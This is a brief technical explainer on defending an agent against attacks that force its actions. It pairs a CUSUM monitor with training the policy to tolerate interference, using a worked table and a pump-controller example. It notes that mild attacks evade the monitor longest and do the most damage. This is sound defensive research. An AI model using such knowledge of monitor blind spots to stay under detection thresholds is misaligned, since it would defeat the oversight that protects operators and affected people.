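Monitors detect strong attacks quickly but may need hundreds of steps to detect mild ones. Defenders can train a policy to withstand mild attacks, but training it to withstand strong ones may greatly reduce its normal performance. They can therefore use the monitor's detection speed to decide how much interference the policy should be trained to tolerate.

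Suppose the five-action agent performs 100-step tasks, and an attacker forces the fifth action with probability ε at each step. The defender uses a CUSUM monitor tuned to this attack, with a threshold of 9.2 nats.

| ε | Evidence per step (nats) | Steps under attack | Extra damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.013 | 100 | 18 |
| 0.07 | 0.10 | 95 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 6 | 26 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2 | 18 |

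The most harmful attack is close to the weakest one that the monitor can detect before the task ends. Training the policy for ε of about 0.07 would protect it where the monitor helps least. For example, a pump controller might learn to keep the tank a little lower so that an occasional minute at full speed doesn't cause an overflow. Training for ε = 0.5 would make the controller much more cautious in order to protect against an attack that the monitor stops within about six steps.

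Neither defence is enough if a single action can do irreversible harm. The defender has to make that action impossible, for instance with an overflow pipe that works whatever the pump does.
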